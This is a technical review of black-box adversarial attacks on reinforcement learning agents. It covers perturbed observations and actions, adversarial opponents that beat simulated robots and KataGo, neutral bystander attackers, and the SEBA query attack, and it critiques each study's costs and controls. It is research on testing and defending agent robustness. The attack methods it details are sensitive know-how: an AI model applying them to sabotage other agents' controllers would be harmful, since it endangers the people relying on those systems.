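The learned adversary had little more effect than random noise. The linear policy from the section on imitators suggests why. The best perturbation shifts that policy's score 168 times as far as a typical random one on Atari, but only about 3 times as far on Hopper. An untrained adversary perturbs roughly at random, so on Hopper many of its first attempts will visibly affect the return. The noise column confirms this, since random perturbations alone reduce the return on Hopper by a third. On Atari, at these budgets, almost every attempt leaves the game unchanged, so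 the reward carries hardly any information about which pixels to alter.

More training or a larger perturbation budget might help, since Sun and colleagues tested only equal training lengths and very small perturbations. Their own method, PA-AD, reduces the number of options the adversary must learn to choose from. Its learning component only picks which action the victim should take, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. A gradient attack then finds the pixel changes, but it needs the victim's parameters or a surrogate. For robots controlled from camera images, SEBA addresses the same problem by learning its own models.

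### advRL-GAN

Another way to reduce the number of values the adversary must choose is to perturb a compressed version of the image. *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) does this with advRL-GAN, a method designed to avoid relying on transfer. It builds on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

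At every step of training,

1. an encoder compresses the clean observation s into a set of features;
2. the attack adds a learned perturbation to these features;
3. the generator turns the result into a complete image s̃;
4. the victim acts on s̃, and the attacker records the negated reward.

After each episode, REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, makes the perturbations that preceded low returns more likely. Four losses also give the generator feedback at every step. One rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real, another keeps the features close to a standard normal distribution, and a third penalizes the total difference between s̃ and s. The fourth is meant to push the victim toward its least preferred action at s. Yu and Sun include it because a victim that avoids its best action may still choose a good one.

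The victims were A3C agents for six Atari games, and the attack trained for 800,000 environment steps on each. In the published algorithm, the victim evaluates s at every step to identify its least preferred action, then evaluates s̃ to choose the action it takes. Training therefore requires 1.6 million victim queries per game. An attacker estimating gradients by central differences would make that many queries in 28 decisions. During the attack, the encoder and generator do not query the victim.

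Using the victim's least preferred action requires more access than Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary does. The attacker needs the victim's action probabilities for state s and must obtain them without letting the victim act on s.

It is also unclear how this loss works. The published formula is

L = −E[ Σᵢ p(aᵢ) · log π_att(s) ]

where p(aᵢ) is 1 for the victim's least preferred action and 0 for all others, and π_att is the attacker's policy. The logarithm is the same for every action, so the sum doesn't depend on which action is the worst. Yu and Sun may have meant the victim's probability of choosing that action at s̃. But training the generator on that probability would normally require gradients through the victim, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attack network could also have an output for actions that the paper doesn't describe.

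The question matters because the loss has a large effect. Yu and Sun retrained the attack with one component removed at a time. Without this loss, the Breakout victim's score rose from 38 to about 66, and the Pong victim's from −12 to 20.5, almost exactly its score without an attack. So in Pong, the reversed reward was not enough to produce a working attack. Removing either the feature loss or the image-difference loss had the same effect in Pong, so training seems to succeed only when all three losses are carefully balanced.

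### The comparison with transferred perturbations

Yu and Sun compared advRL-GAN with six gradient and optimization attacks, each computed once on the victim and once on a surrogate with a different architecture. For each of these two versions, the table gives the lowest score that any of the six attacks achieved. The best transferred attack was FGSM in Pong and C&W in Breakout and Chopper Command. Carlini and Wagner developed C&W for image classifiers, and it balances the size of a change against its effect. The last two columns give the average change per pixel, in ten-thousandths of the brightness range.

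| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best transferred attack | Best white-box attack | Change, advRL-GAN | Change, best transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 38.23 | 44.40 | 3.50 | 0.95 | 3.55 |
| Pong | 20.62 | −12.07 | 19.50 | −21.00 | 1.55 | 30.00 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260.0 | 1,766.7 | 1,890.0 | 250.0 | 18.15 | 35.91 |

For Pong, the best white-box figure here leaves out a printed average of −22, which is below the lowest possible score.

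In two of the three games, advRL-GAN was only slightly ahead of the best transferred attack. It removed 89% of the score in Breakout, compared with 87%, and 46% in Chopper Command, compared with 42%. The results are averages over ten trials with no measure of spread, so these gaps could be due to chance. The Chopper Command figure may come from fewer than ten trials, because the game awards points in hundreds and ten such scores can't average 1,766.7.

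The case for avoiding transfer thus rests mainly on Pong, where the transferred attacks had almost no effect. But Yu and Sun limited the gradient attacks in Pong to changing each pixel by at most 0.003. Pan and colleagues succeeded in Pong with FGSM through a surrogate at ε = 0.005, though their surrogate was trained with the same algorithm as the victim. Yu and Sun did not test whether their transferred attacks would work with a slightly larger budget.

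The choice of attack also matters. When He and colleagues used surrogates with different architectures, FGSM barely affected Pong agents either, but PA-AD and AAT still did heavy damage. The Pong result is good evidence that simple gradient attacks transfer poorly between architectures at very small budgets, but it doesn't show that surrogates are useless in Pong.

The FGSM attacks had a maximum change per pixel, whereas advRL-GAN had only a penalty on the total change. Its average change in Pong was about a twentieth of the transferred attack's, but single pixels could change by much more than the average. If the victim reads 28,224 values, as other Atari agents do, the changes add up to about 4.4 times the brightness range of one pixel, enough to change 44 pixels by a tenth of that range each. Yu and Sun's pictures show that the changes concentrate on important objects, such as the paddle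 and ball in Breakout and the right-hand paddle in Pong. A surrogate attack with the same freedom might also have done better, as it did for Huang and colleagues when they limited the total change instead of the change per pixel.

The comparison doesn't include a random-noise control. Applying random changes of the same size to the same objects would test whether the attack found a damaging pattern or merely obscured the ball.

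Yu and Sun do not report how long the surrogates trained or how well they played, so their training can't be compared directly with advRL-GAN's. If each surrogate took 200 million steps, like those of Huang and colleagues, advRL-GAN would have used 0.4% as many as one surrogate. But all its steps involve the victim, and at 15 decisions a second they take about 15 hours of disturbed play. The attacker would probably have to repeat at least part of that training for every new victim, whereas one surrogate can work against several victims.

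### Altering actions instead of observations

The same method works when the attacker alters the victim's actions. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that adds a perturbation to the victim's chosen action before it reaches the motors. The victims were two simulated vehicles that drive to a goal, and the adversary tried to bring them to a different one. Its reward at each step was the reduction in distance to the new goal, with a penalty if the vehicle reached the original one. The attacker therefore has to know where the vehicle is relative to both goals, but does not need the victim's reward.

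The adversary has only two numbers to perturb in each of these victims' actions, so it avoids the difficulty with images. But the victim still sees its true situation and can correct its course at the next step, which it couldn't do if the attack changed its observations.

Lee and colleagues trained victims and adversaries with PPO for 5 million steps each. They assume the attacker has a working copy or surrogate of both the victim and its environment. Training the adversary takes 5 million victim queries, one per step. During the attack, the adversary only reads the action the victim produces anyway.

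Adversaries that saw less did better. When the two goals were at least 0.5 apart, an adversary that saw the victim's action and the distance to its own goal brought the simpler vehicle to that goal 11.1 times per 1,000-step episode, while one that also saw the victim's sensor readings did so 6.2 times. For the more complex vehicle, the figures were 5.5 and 1.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the action already contains the relevant information and that the sensor readings act as noise in training. Training was unreliable with either input. For the simpler vehicle, four of the five adversaries with the smaller input learned well, compared with two of the five with the larger one.

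An attacker who controls neither channel can still train against the victim as its opponent in a game, changing only the opponent's own moves.

### Choosing one agent in a team

When the victim is a team, the attacker must also choose which agent to attack. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, which perturbs one agent at a time. A learned policy first picks the agent and then the action that agent should take. The policy's reward is the negative of the team's reward, and it trains with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also encourages varied choices.

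Like PA-AD, AdapAM uses a gradient attack to compute the changes to the observation's pixels or numbers. The attacker records pairs of observations and actions from the team, trains a model to imitate each agent, and uses C&W to find a small perturbation that makes the imitator take the chosen action. AdapAM therefore combines trial and error with transfer. Chen, Wang and colleagues credit C&W with a 100% success rate, but that rate can apply only to the imitator, and the same perturbation may fail against the real agent.

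They tested AdapAM on eight tasks, including StarCraft battles and simulated football. The table compares how AdapAM and MASafe affect the team's win rate. In these tests, MASafe added random perturbations to every agent's observations. The last two columns give the largest change to any coordinate.

| Task | No attack | AdapAM | Random, all agents | Change, AdapAM | Change, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
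| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Random perturbation did about as much damage as AdapAM, and slightly more in the two largest battles, but it interfered much more, with changes two to three times as large applied to the whole team. However, these teams clearly fail under strong noise, and the comparison doesn't include random noise of the same size on the same agent, so it doesn't isolate the value of AdapAM's perturbations.

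The attack needs more access than the label "strict black-box" suggests. The paper describes an attacker who sees only the agents' observations and actions, but the attacker's learned policy also takes the full state of the environment as input and trains on the team's reward. The threat model also lets the attacker override the chosen agent's actions during training, as a driver can override an automated car. Each training step runs the whole team, so it takes one victim query per agent. The attack itself makes no extra queries, but it still has to read the full state at each step to choose its target. By contrast, the attack by Andam and colleagues needs only the agents' observations, the number of agents, and the size and range of each observation.

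## Attacks through an opponent's moves

The attacks described so far alter the observations the victim receives or the actions it sends out. An attacker who can reach neither may still be able to enter the victim's environment as another player. For example, a driver can't edit the images from another car's camera but can steer in front of that car. The attacker needs no write access to the observation channel because the victim's own sensors pick up what the attacker's player does.

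### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on two-player games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo each robot tries to stay standing longer than the other. The victims were agents that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2018 after training them by self-play (against earlier versions of their opponents) for 680 to 1,360 million environment steps.

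The victim's policy stays fixed, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack. Gleave and colleagues trained the opponent with PPO for 20 million steps, rewarding it at the end of each episode for a win and penalizing it for a loss or a draw. Like any other player, the opponent observed its own body and the positions of the victim's joints, but it had no access to the victim's parameters or activations.

One such run takes 1.5% to 3% as many steps as the victim's training, and about eight hours on four processor cores. Each step adds to both preparation counts, but the finished adversary needs no extra queries. The whole experiment took more computation, because Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim and reported the best. They also tried 100 random combinations of training settings. If each trial had run for 20 million steps, the search would have taken two billion steps, more than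 any victim's training. Later attackers could avoid most of this extra computation by reusing the published settings.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so the runner could no longer see the opponent move. The table shows how often the opponent won.

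| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner's view masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner almost always won once its view of the adversary was masked, which should not have happened if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way. The adversary's posture therefore works much like an observation perturbation, except that the attacker can produce only observations that a real body can cause.

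Facing an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to produce this effect. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. They won 30% to 50% in some Kick and Defend match-ups, so a high win rate there is weaker evidence of a learned attack.

The attack was also less reliable in Sumo, where the adversary loses if it falls. One adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its humanoid victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Against four-legged robots, adversaries won far less often. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's observation, 15 instead of 24. These robots may also be harder to unbalance.

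Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner. These new adversaries also beat the original runner, although the original adversary rarely beat the retrained runner. As with Xiong and colleagues' controllers, transfer depended on which agent was the surrogate and which was the victim.

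### What the attack on KataGo asks of the victim's network

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. Before playing a move, the program normally searches a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. With more than about 128 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

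The adversary is a smaller network of the same type with its own tree search. In self-play, a search can predict the other player's moves with the searching program's own network, because both sides use it. That would be a poor prediction here, so Wang and colleagues use the victim's network instead. For each visit, the search

1. starts from the current position and follows the continuations explored so far;
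2. at the adversary's turns, takes the move c with the highest value of V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c));
3. at the victim's turns, gives the position to the victim's network and draws a move from the probabilities it returns;
4. adds the first new position it reaches to the tree.

V(c) is the average value that the adversary's network assigns to the positions explored after move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of positions explored from the current point, and n(c) is the number explored after c, so the second term favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. The constant α sets the weight of this term. The counts and averages exclude unfinished positions in which the victim is to move. After 600 visits, the adversary usually plays the move it has explored most.

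The third step requires more access than ordinary play. The attacker has to submit positions that never occur in the game and receive probabilities for every move, while an opponent on a Go server sees only the move the program plays. Wang and colleagues call this "gray-box" access, although the attack uses neither parameters nor gradients. Someone who runs KataGo at home has this access, but also has the weights, which are public. Attacking without the weights would matter more for a commercial program that hides them but exposes its network's output.

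Training also relied on earlier versions of KataGo's network, which had been published. A new adversary loses almost every game against the finished program, so it started against early versions and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. The later stages increased the amount of search the victim used. An attacker could not build the same sequence against a product with a single version and a fixed level of play.

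### Training cost and win rates

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that played without search. It won 99.9% of games against the latest of these versions by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

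Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost every game. They repeated the attack on this version and obtained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table shows how the second adversary's win rate against the modified KataGo, playing with 4,096 visits, grew with training.

| GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
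|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The last thousand GPU-days of training thus added less than two percentage points at this level of search, though some of that training was against victims that searched much more. The finished adversary won 97.3% of games against the unmodified program with 4,096 visits. In 50 games at each level, it won 82% against one million visits and 72% against ten million. With ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

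The adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation but less than 2% as many games, about 1.01 million compared with 56.6 million. Most of that computation went to running the victim, whose search reached 131,072 visits per move by the end. The adversary's own search also queries the victim's network. If it makes 100 moves per game and each takes 300 queries, a million games require about 30 billion queries. Unlike the robot adversaries, this one keeps querying a copy of the victim whenever it plays.

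Despite this training, the adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing well.

### From KataGo to other Go programs

An attacker who can't query the target program can train an adversary against a local copy of KataGo, using it as a surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested this against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than humans. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

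These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally be expected to win almost none of these games. The rates probably dropped partly because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the other player's moves. Many of those predictions would be wrong against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

A person can adapt to unexpected replies. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that someone else ran on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero when it was searching with 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo and two more programs. So the weakness is more common among Go programs than the adversary's own transfer rates suggest. These human attacks needed no queries to the target's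 network, but they depended on the compute-intensive search that had found the strategy.

Adversaries trained against one version of KataGo did not always beat others. An adversary trained against the latest network also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did poorly against a much earlier one. Adversaries trained against that early version did not transfer well to the later ones. An old or weak copy of a program may therefore be a poor surrogate for later versions.

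### Attacks on defended versions of KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary became steadily less effective and won none of 50 games against a network released in May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. Using a variation of the same strategy, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits. The extra training used about half as much compute as the original attack, and the adversary won about half as often. The defence increased the compute needed for an attack but did not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training of this kind might eventually make exploiting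 KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

The earlier rule against passing created a new weakness. Another adversary learned to set up positions where passing is the right move. It consistently beat KataGo with the rule but lost to KataGo without it, so an attack can also fail to transfer because it exploits a defence that the other agent lacks.

### Training against an imitation

The KataGo attack needs the victim's network to predict the victim's moves, and the robot attack needs millions of steps of play against the victim. A learned model might reduce either requirement. *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021) tested two ways of using such a model in Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of 11.

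The attacker starts with recordings of the victim's observations, actions and rewards in normal games. The attacker then trains an imitator against a second network, as in Chen, Guo and colleagues' attack, but the imitator also learns from the victim's rewards, so that it will still play sensibly where its imitation is inaccurate. After 3 million training steps, the imitator's preferred action matched the victim's 67% of the time.

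Casper trained an adversary against the imitator for 10 million steps and then against the real victim for 5 million. The comparison adversary trained against the victim for all 15 million of its steps. The imitation route therefore cut interactive play with the victim by two thirds, but it also needed about 3 million recorded steps. This brought its total to about 18 million environment steps, compared with 15 million for the other adversary.

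The pretrained adversary did well against the victim from their first game, but this doesn't show that the imitation was responsible. The victims were weak players, outscoring untrained agents by only about three points per game. The comparison adversaries did about as well against each other's victims as against their own, which suggests that they had learned to play football rather than to exploit one agent. Casper points out that practice against any opponent might have given the same head start. The experiment also had only two trials.

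### Giving the opponent a model of the victim

Casper also used the learned model in a different way, by adding its predictions to the adversary's observations during training against the real victim. A predicted action tells the adversary what the victim is about to do. An estimate of the victim's future reward helps too, because the two players' interests are nearly opposite:

V_adversary(s) ≈ −V_victim(s)

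An adversary with a good estimate of the right-hand side can learn its own value function quickly. Casper compared two learned models of the victim with the victim's true outputs over 5 million training steps. The true outputs and one of the learned models seemed to speed up training. That learned model imitated the victim less accurately, matching its preferred action only 27% and 36% of the time in the two trials, while the other matched it 67% of the time but showed no clear benefit. These differences could be due to chance, because there were few trials and training varied so much.

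The follow-up, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), gave adversaries the victim's real internal information instead of a learned estimate. The victims were 20 football agents, each trained for 50 million steps. One type of adversary saw the victim's action probabilities and estimated value at each step. Another saw the activations of the last layer before those outputs, and a third saw all of these. A control adversary saw only the game.

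All three types outperformed the control. The two that received activations did as well after 5 million steps of play against the victim as the control did after 50 million, and they still scored higher at the end of training. Receiving only the probabilities and value helped less.

The adversary needs this information at every step of the attack, as the victim chooses its move. Both football players observe the same state, so an attacker with an exact copy of the victim could calculate the activations with one extra query per step, but would need access to the network's internals. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually have this access and outsiders do not, so they present the method mainly as a way for developers to test their own agents.

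These experiments show that accurate internal information can reduce the number of samples an attacker needs, but they do not show that a model learned from recordings does the same. The KataGo results suggest that the value of accurate predictions depends on the adversary. When KataGo used 8 visits, the first adversary won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's moves from KataGo's network alone, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's full search. The fully trained second adversary gained nothing from the full simulation against victims using up to 128 visits.

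Training an imitator may also take so many samples that it saves none. Wang and colleagues considered replacing their queries to KataGo's network with an imitator trained from scratch, but did not test it. They cited Bui and colleagues, who needed tens of millions of steps to imitate controllers for simulated robots, and expected Go to require even more.

### Attackers who are not opponents

An attacker can also use a player that doesn't compete with the victim. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders, such as neutral soldiers in a StarCraft battle or other cars on a road, to make the victims fail at their own task. The attacker doesn't see the victims' observations, actions or rewards, or the full state of the game during an episode, but it does learn the outcome and the victims' condition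 when the episode ends.

A single result per episode says little about which moves mattered, so Peng and colleagues train a network M with a memory of past observations to divide it among the steps. Its loss is

(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²

where R is the reward for the whole episode, calculated from its outcome, and oₜ is what the bystanders observe at step t. The network's outputs then serve as step-by-step rewards for training the bystanders. The table gives the victims' success rates.

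| Task | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1m | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, 1c_vs_30zg | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, MMM | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

The comparison doesn't include bystanders that move at random, so some of the damage may come from extra soldiers or cars being in the way, especially at the intersection, where three adversarial cars surround one victim.

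The attacker needs very little information about the victims but has to watch them play a very large number of games. On the 8m map, where the victims are a team of eight soldiers, training with two bystanders took about 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million using a conventional reward. If an episode lasts 50 steps, 2 million episodes amount to 100 million environment steps, five times as many as Gleave and colleagues used for one robot adversary. That would be 800 million victim queries if all eight victims acted at every step.

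## SEBA, a query attack that learns its own models

Trial and error against a victim takes many samples, and on images it may fail altogether, as Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary did against Atari agents. SEBA, short for "sample-efficient black-box attacks", is meant to avoid both problems. Huang, Jin and colleagues, a different group from the Huang and colleagues of 2017, released it in November 2025 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The attacker queries the victim during preparation, trains several networks on the answers, and then attacks using only one of those networks. The paper reports the number of environment steps, victim queries in preparation, and victim queries per attacked step.

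Most of the victims control simulated robots from images. The attacker can submit an image and see the action the victim chooses, but has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients and doesn't need its action scores. Like the learned adversary, the attacker needs the victim's reward.

### A critic for the victim under attack

SEBA's perturbations come from a generator, a network G that reads the clean frame s and outputs a change for every pixel. The altered frame is

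s̃ = s + clip(G(s), −ε, ε)

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. To find out which changes do lasting harm, the attacker trains a critic, Q(s̃, a). It estimates the discounted reward that the victim will collect after it sees s̃ and takes action a.

The victim acts on s̃, the environment returns a reward r and a new frame, and the generator alters that frame too, giving s̃′. The critic then moves its estimate toward the target

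y = r + γ · Q(s̃′, a′)

where a′ is the victim's action at s̃′. The loss is half the squared difference between Q(s̃, a) and y. If the reward is 0.8, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next frame is 20, the target is 20.6, and an estimate of 30 for the current frame would move down. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic this way. SEBA's critic differs in that it learns from altered frames, so it estimates what the victim earns while the attack continues.

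The generator has a second opponent, a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a frame is clean. The generator minimizes the average of

−log D(s̃) + λ · Q(s̃, a)

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the altered frame as clean, and the second is small when the critic predicts a low return. Huang, Jin and colleagues set λ to 1. The discriminator minimizes the average of −log D(s) − log(1 − D(s̃)), which pushes its output toward 1 on clean frames and 0 on altered ones.

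Yu and Sun's advRL-GAN has a generator and discriminator similar to SEBA's, but it learns from the victim's rewards by trial and error. SEBA instead uses a critic to turn those rewards into a gradient for every pixel.

Training the critic and the generator together tends to be unstable, because each change to the generator also changes the returns that the critic is trying to estimate. SEBA therefore alternates:

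1. Keep the generator and discriminator fixed, run the victim on altered frames, and train the critic for 5,000 steps.
2. Keep the critic fixed, and train the generator and discriminator for 5,000 steps.
3. Repeat both stages 20 times.

### A world model to replace the environment

To reduce the number of environment steps, the attacker also trains a world model, which predicts the next frame and reward. Its design comes from IRIS, an agent that Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, trained inside such a model. One network compresses each frame into a short sequence of symbols, z. A transformer then predicts the next symbols and the reward from the earlier symbols and actions, and a decoder turns the predicted symbols back into a picture. The loss adds the prediction errors for symbols and rewards:

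−log p(zₜ₊₁ | z₁…zₜ, a₁…aₜ) + (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

where r̂ is the predicted reward. Micheli and colleagues point out that a world model has to stay accurate over long periods if an agent is to learn in it. SEBA asks for less, because it predicts only four steps ahead before it returns to a real frame.

Each real step thus yields five training frames, one real and four predicted. The attacker has to query the victim on all five, because the world model predicts how the environment responds to an action but not which action the victim would take. This accounts for the published totals of 160,000 real steps and 800,000 victim queries.

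When Huang, Jin and colleagues removed the world model, the attack did almost the same damage and still used 800,000 victim queries, but it needed 800,000 environment steps. The world model therefore cuts environment steps by four fifths without reducing queries. To reduce queries too, the attacker would need a model that imitates the victim to choose the actions in predicted frames, and its mistakes would distort the critic.

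Even the saving in environment steps depends on the attacker's access to the victim. By this account, 640,000 of the queries use synthetic images, so the attacker needs a private copy of the victim or a service that accepts any image. An attacker who can only alter frames while the victim is running would need the version without a world model. At 20 decisions a second, 160,000 steps take about two hours, 800,000 take 11 hours, and the 4 million steps of the learned adversary in the same experiments take 56 hours.

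### Queries, but gradients from a surrogate

SEBA has features of both routes. It queries the victim hundreds of thousands of times, but it never estimates the victim's gradient from the answers. Instead, it takes gradients from the critic, which Huang, Jin and colleagues call a "differentiable surrogate for the victim policy". The perturbations must then transfer to the victim, as in any surrogate attack.

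The value estimator of Inkawhich and colleagues is the closest to SEBA's critic of the surrogates described so far, but it learned only from normal play. SEBA's critic learns from frames that the generator has altered, and it learns from new ones after each change to the generator. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute for image classifiers in a similar loop.

The critic's gradient is less direct than the generator's loss suggests. The attacker can't differentiate through the victim, so the loss treats a as a fixed action, the one the victim returned, and the gradient measures only how Q changes with the image. But once the action is fixed, the image doesn't affect what the robot does. A perfect critic that recognized the true state behind every altered image would therefore give the same estimate for any perturbation, and the generator would learn nothing from it.

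SEBA probably works because its critic mistakenly attributes some of a drop in reward to the altered frame instead of the victim's action. Suppose a clean frame makes the victim step right, which is worth 10 points, and an altered frame makes it step left, which is worth 2. The altered frame and the bad action always occur together in the training data, so the critic may attribute the drop to either. To the extent that it attributes the drop to the frame, its gradient points toward pixel changes that cause bad actions. Huang, Jin and colleagues do not discuss this.

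The SEBA experiments included a critic trained only on clean frames. This weakened the attack, and the agent's return under attack on the Walker Walk task rose from 36 to 118, but the attack still removed at least 87% of the return on every task. An eavesdropper who records frames, actions and rewards could train a similar critic without altering any frames, but training the generator would still require queries on altered frames.

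### Results on robots controlled from images

The five main victims learned with DrQ-SAC, a version of soft actor-critic that trains on varied copies of its camera images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This limit is about thirty times the one under which attacks halved many of the Atari scores in 2017, and it allows changes large enough to survive rounding.

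Huang, Jin and colleagues compared SEBA with two query attacks made for image classifiers, SimBA and Square. SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), tries to lower a score by changing the image in a random direction, and keeps the change if the score falls. If it doesn't, SimBA tries the opposite direction, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) explains. Each direction takes at most two queries, so SimBA's 400 queries per frame are enough for at least 200 directions. Square, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in *Square Attack* (2019), changes square patches at random positions.

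The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. "PGD" is projected gradient descent, and "action difference" is the attack that changes the victim's action as much as possible.

| Task | No attack | SEBA | SimBA | Square | Learned adversary | PGD, white-box | Action difference, white-box | PA-AD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 1.6 | 52 | 183 | 272 | 151 | 29 | 147 |
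| Walker Walk | 944 | 36 | 69 | 752 | 631 | 343 | 150 | 324 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 17 | 33 | 258 | 326 | 118 | 39 | 186 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 871 | 593 | 232 | 26 | 45 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 652 | 332 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 25 |

SEBA left the victim with the lowest average return on every task, but its lead over SimBA was small. SEBA removed at least 96% of the return on each task and SimBA at least 92%, and the order of attacks means little when several leave the victim with almost nothing. On Reacher Hard and Hopper Stand, the difference is within the spread between runs. SEBA's average of 0.3 on Reacher Hard has a standard deviation of 0.9, which nine runs at zero and one at 3 would produce.

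The costs differ far more than the damage:

| | SEBA | Learned adversary | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps in preparation | 160,000 | 4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Victim queries in preparation | 800,000 | 4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Victim queries per attacked step | 0 | 0 | 400 | 202 |

SEBA thus used 1/25 as many environment steps as the learned adversary and 1/5 as many queries. It also did much more damage, so these ratios understate its advantage in this test. Nobody knows how many steps the learned adversary would have needed to match SEBA, or whether it could have.

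SEBA's perturbations were also the least conspicuous by one measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares altered frames with clean ones using the internal features of an image-recognition network. Lower values mean closer agreement. SEBA scored 62, SimBA 78, the learned adversary 93 and Square 118. Removing the discriminator raised SEBA's distance to 97 but left the returns about as low, and it made the attack slightly stronger on Walker Walk.

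The experiments have no random-noise control, which matters because Kos and Song's Pong agent failed under noise not much larger than this budget. Square's results provide an indirect check. Its perturbations stay close to the budget's limit throughout the search, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, yet they reduced the victim's return on Reacher Hard only from 870.9 to 870.7. Since a badly aimed perturbation of nearly full size does no harm there, SEBA's damage on that task must come from the pattern of its perturbations. On Cheetah Run, Square removed 79% of the return, so part of SEBA's damage might have occurred under almost any strong pattern.

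### How the baselines were adapted

Some of the other attacks performed so poorly that their settings were probably part of the reason. PGD used the victim's own gradients and took 20 steps per frame, yet it reduced the return less than SimBA did on four of the five tasks. If both attacks had had the same objective, PGD's exact gradients should have given it a clear advantage over SimBA's 400 trials in 21,168 dimensions.

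SimBA and Square both lower a score, which for a classifier is usually based on the probability of the correct label. A robot controller returns an action and no such probability, so Huang, Jin and colleagues had to choose a different score, which the main text of their paper doesn't specify. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square can beat even white-box attacks on image classifiers. Its failure on Reacher Hard may therefore reflect a poor choice of score, although Square also had only half as many queries as SimBA.

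Huang, Jin and colleagues adapted the learned adversary and PA-AD to images by giving both the same generator architecture as SEBA. On images, the learned adversary has to choose 21,168 numbers per frame by trial and error. Its weakness here is unsurprising, because Sun and colleagues had recommended it for black-box attacks on victims with relatively small observations.

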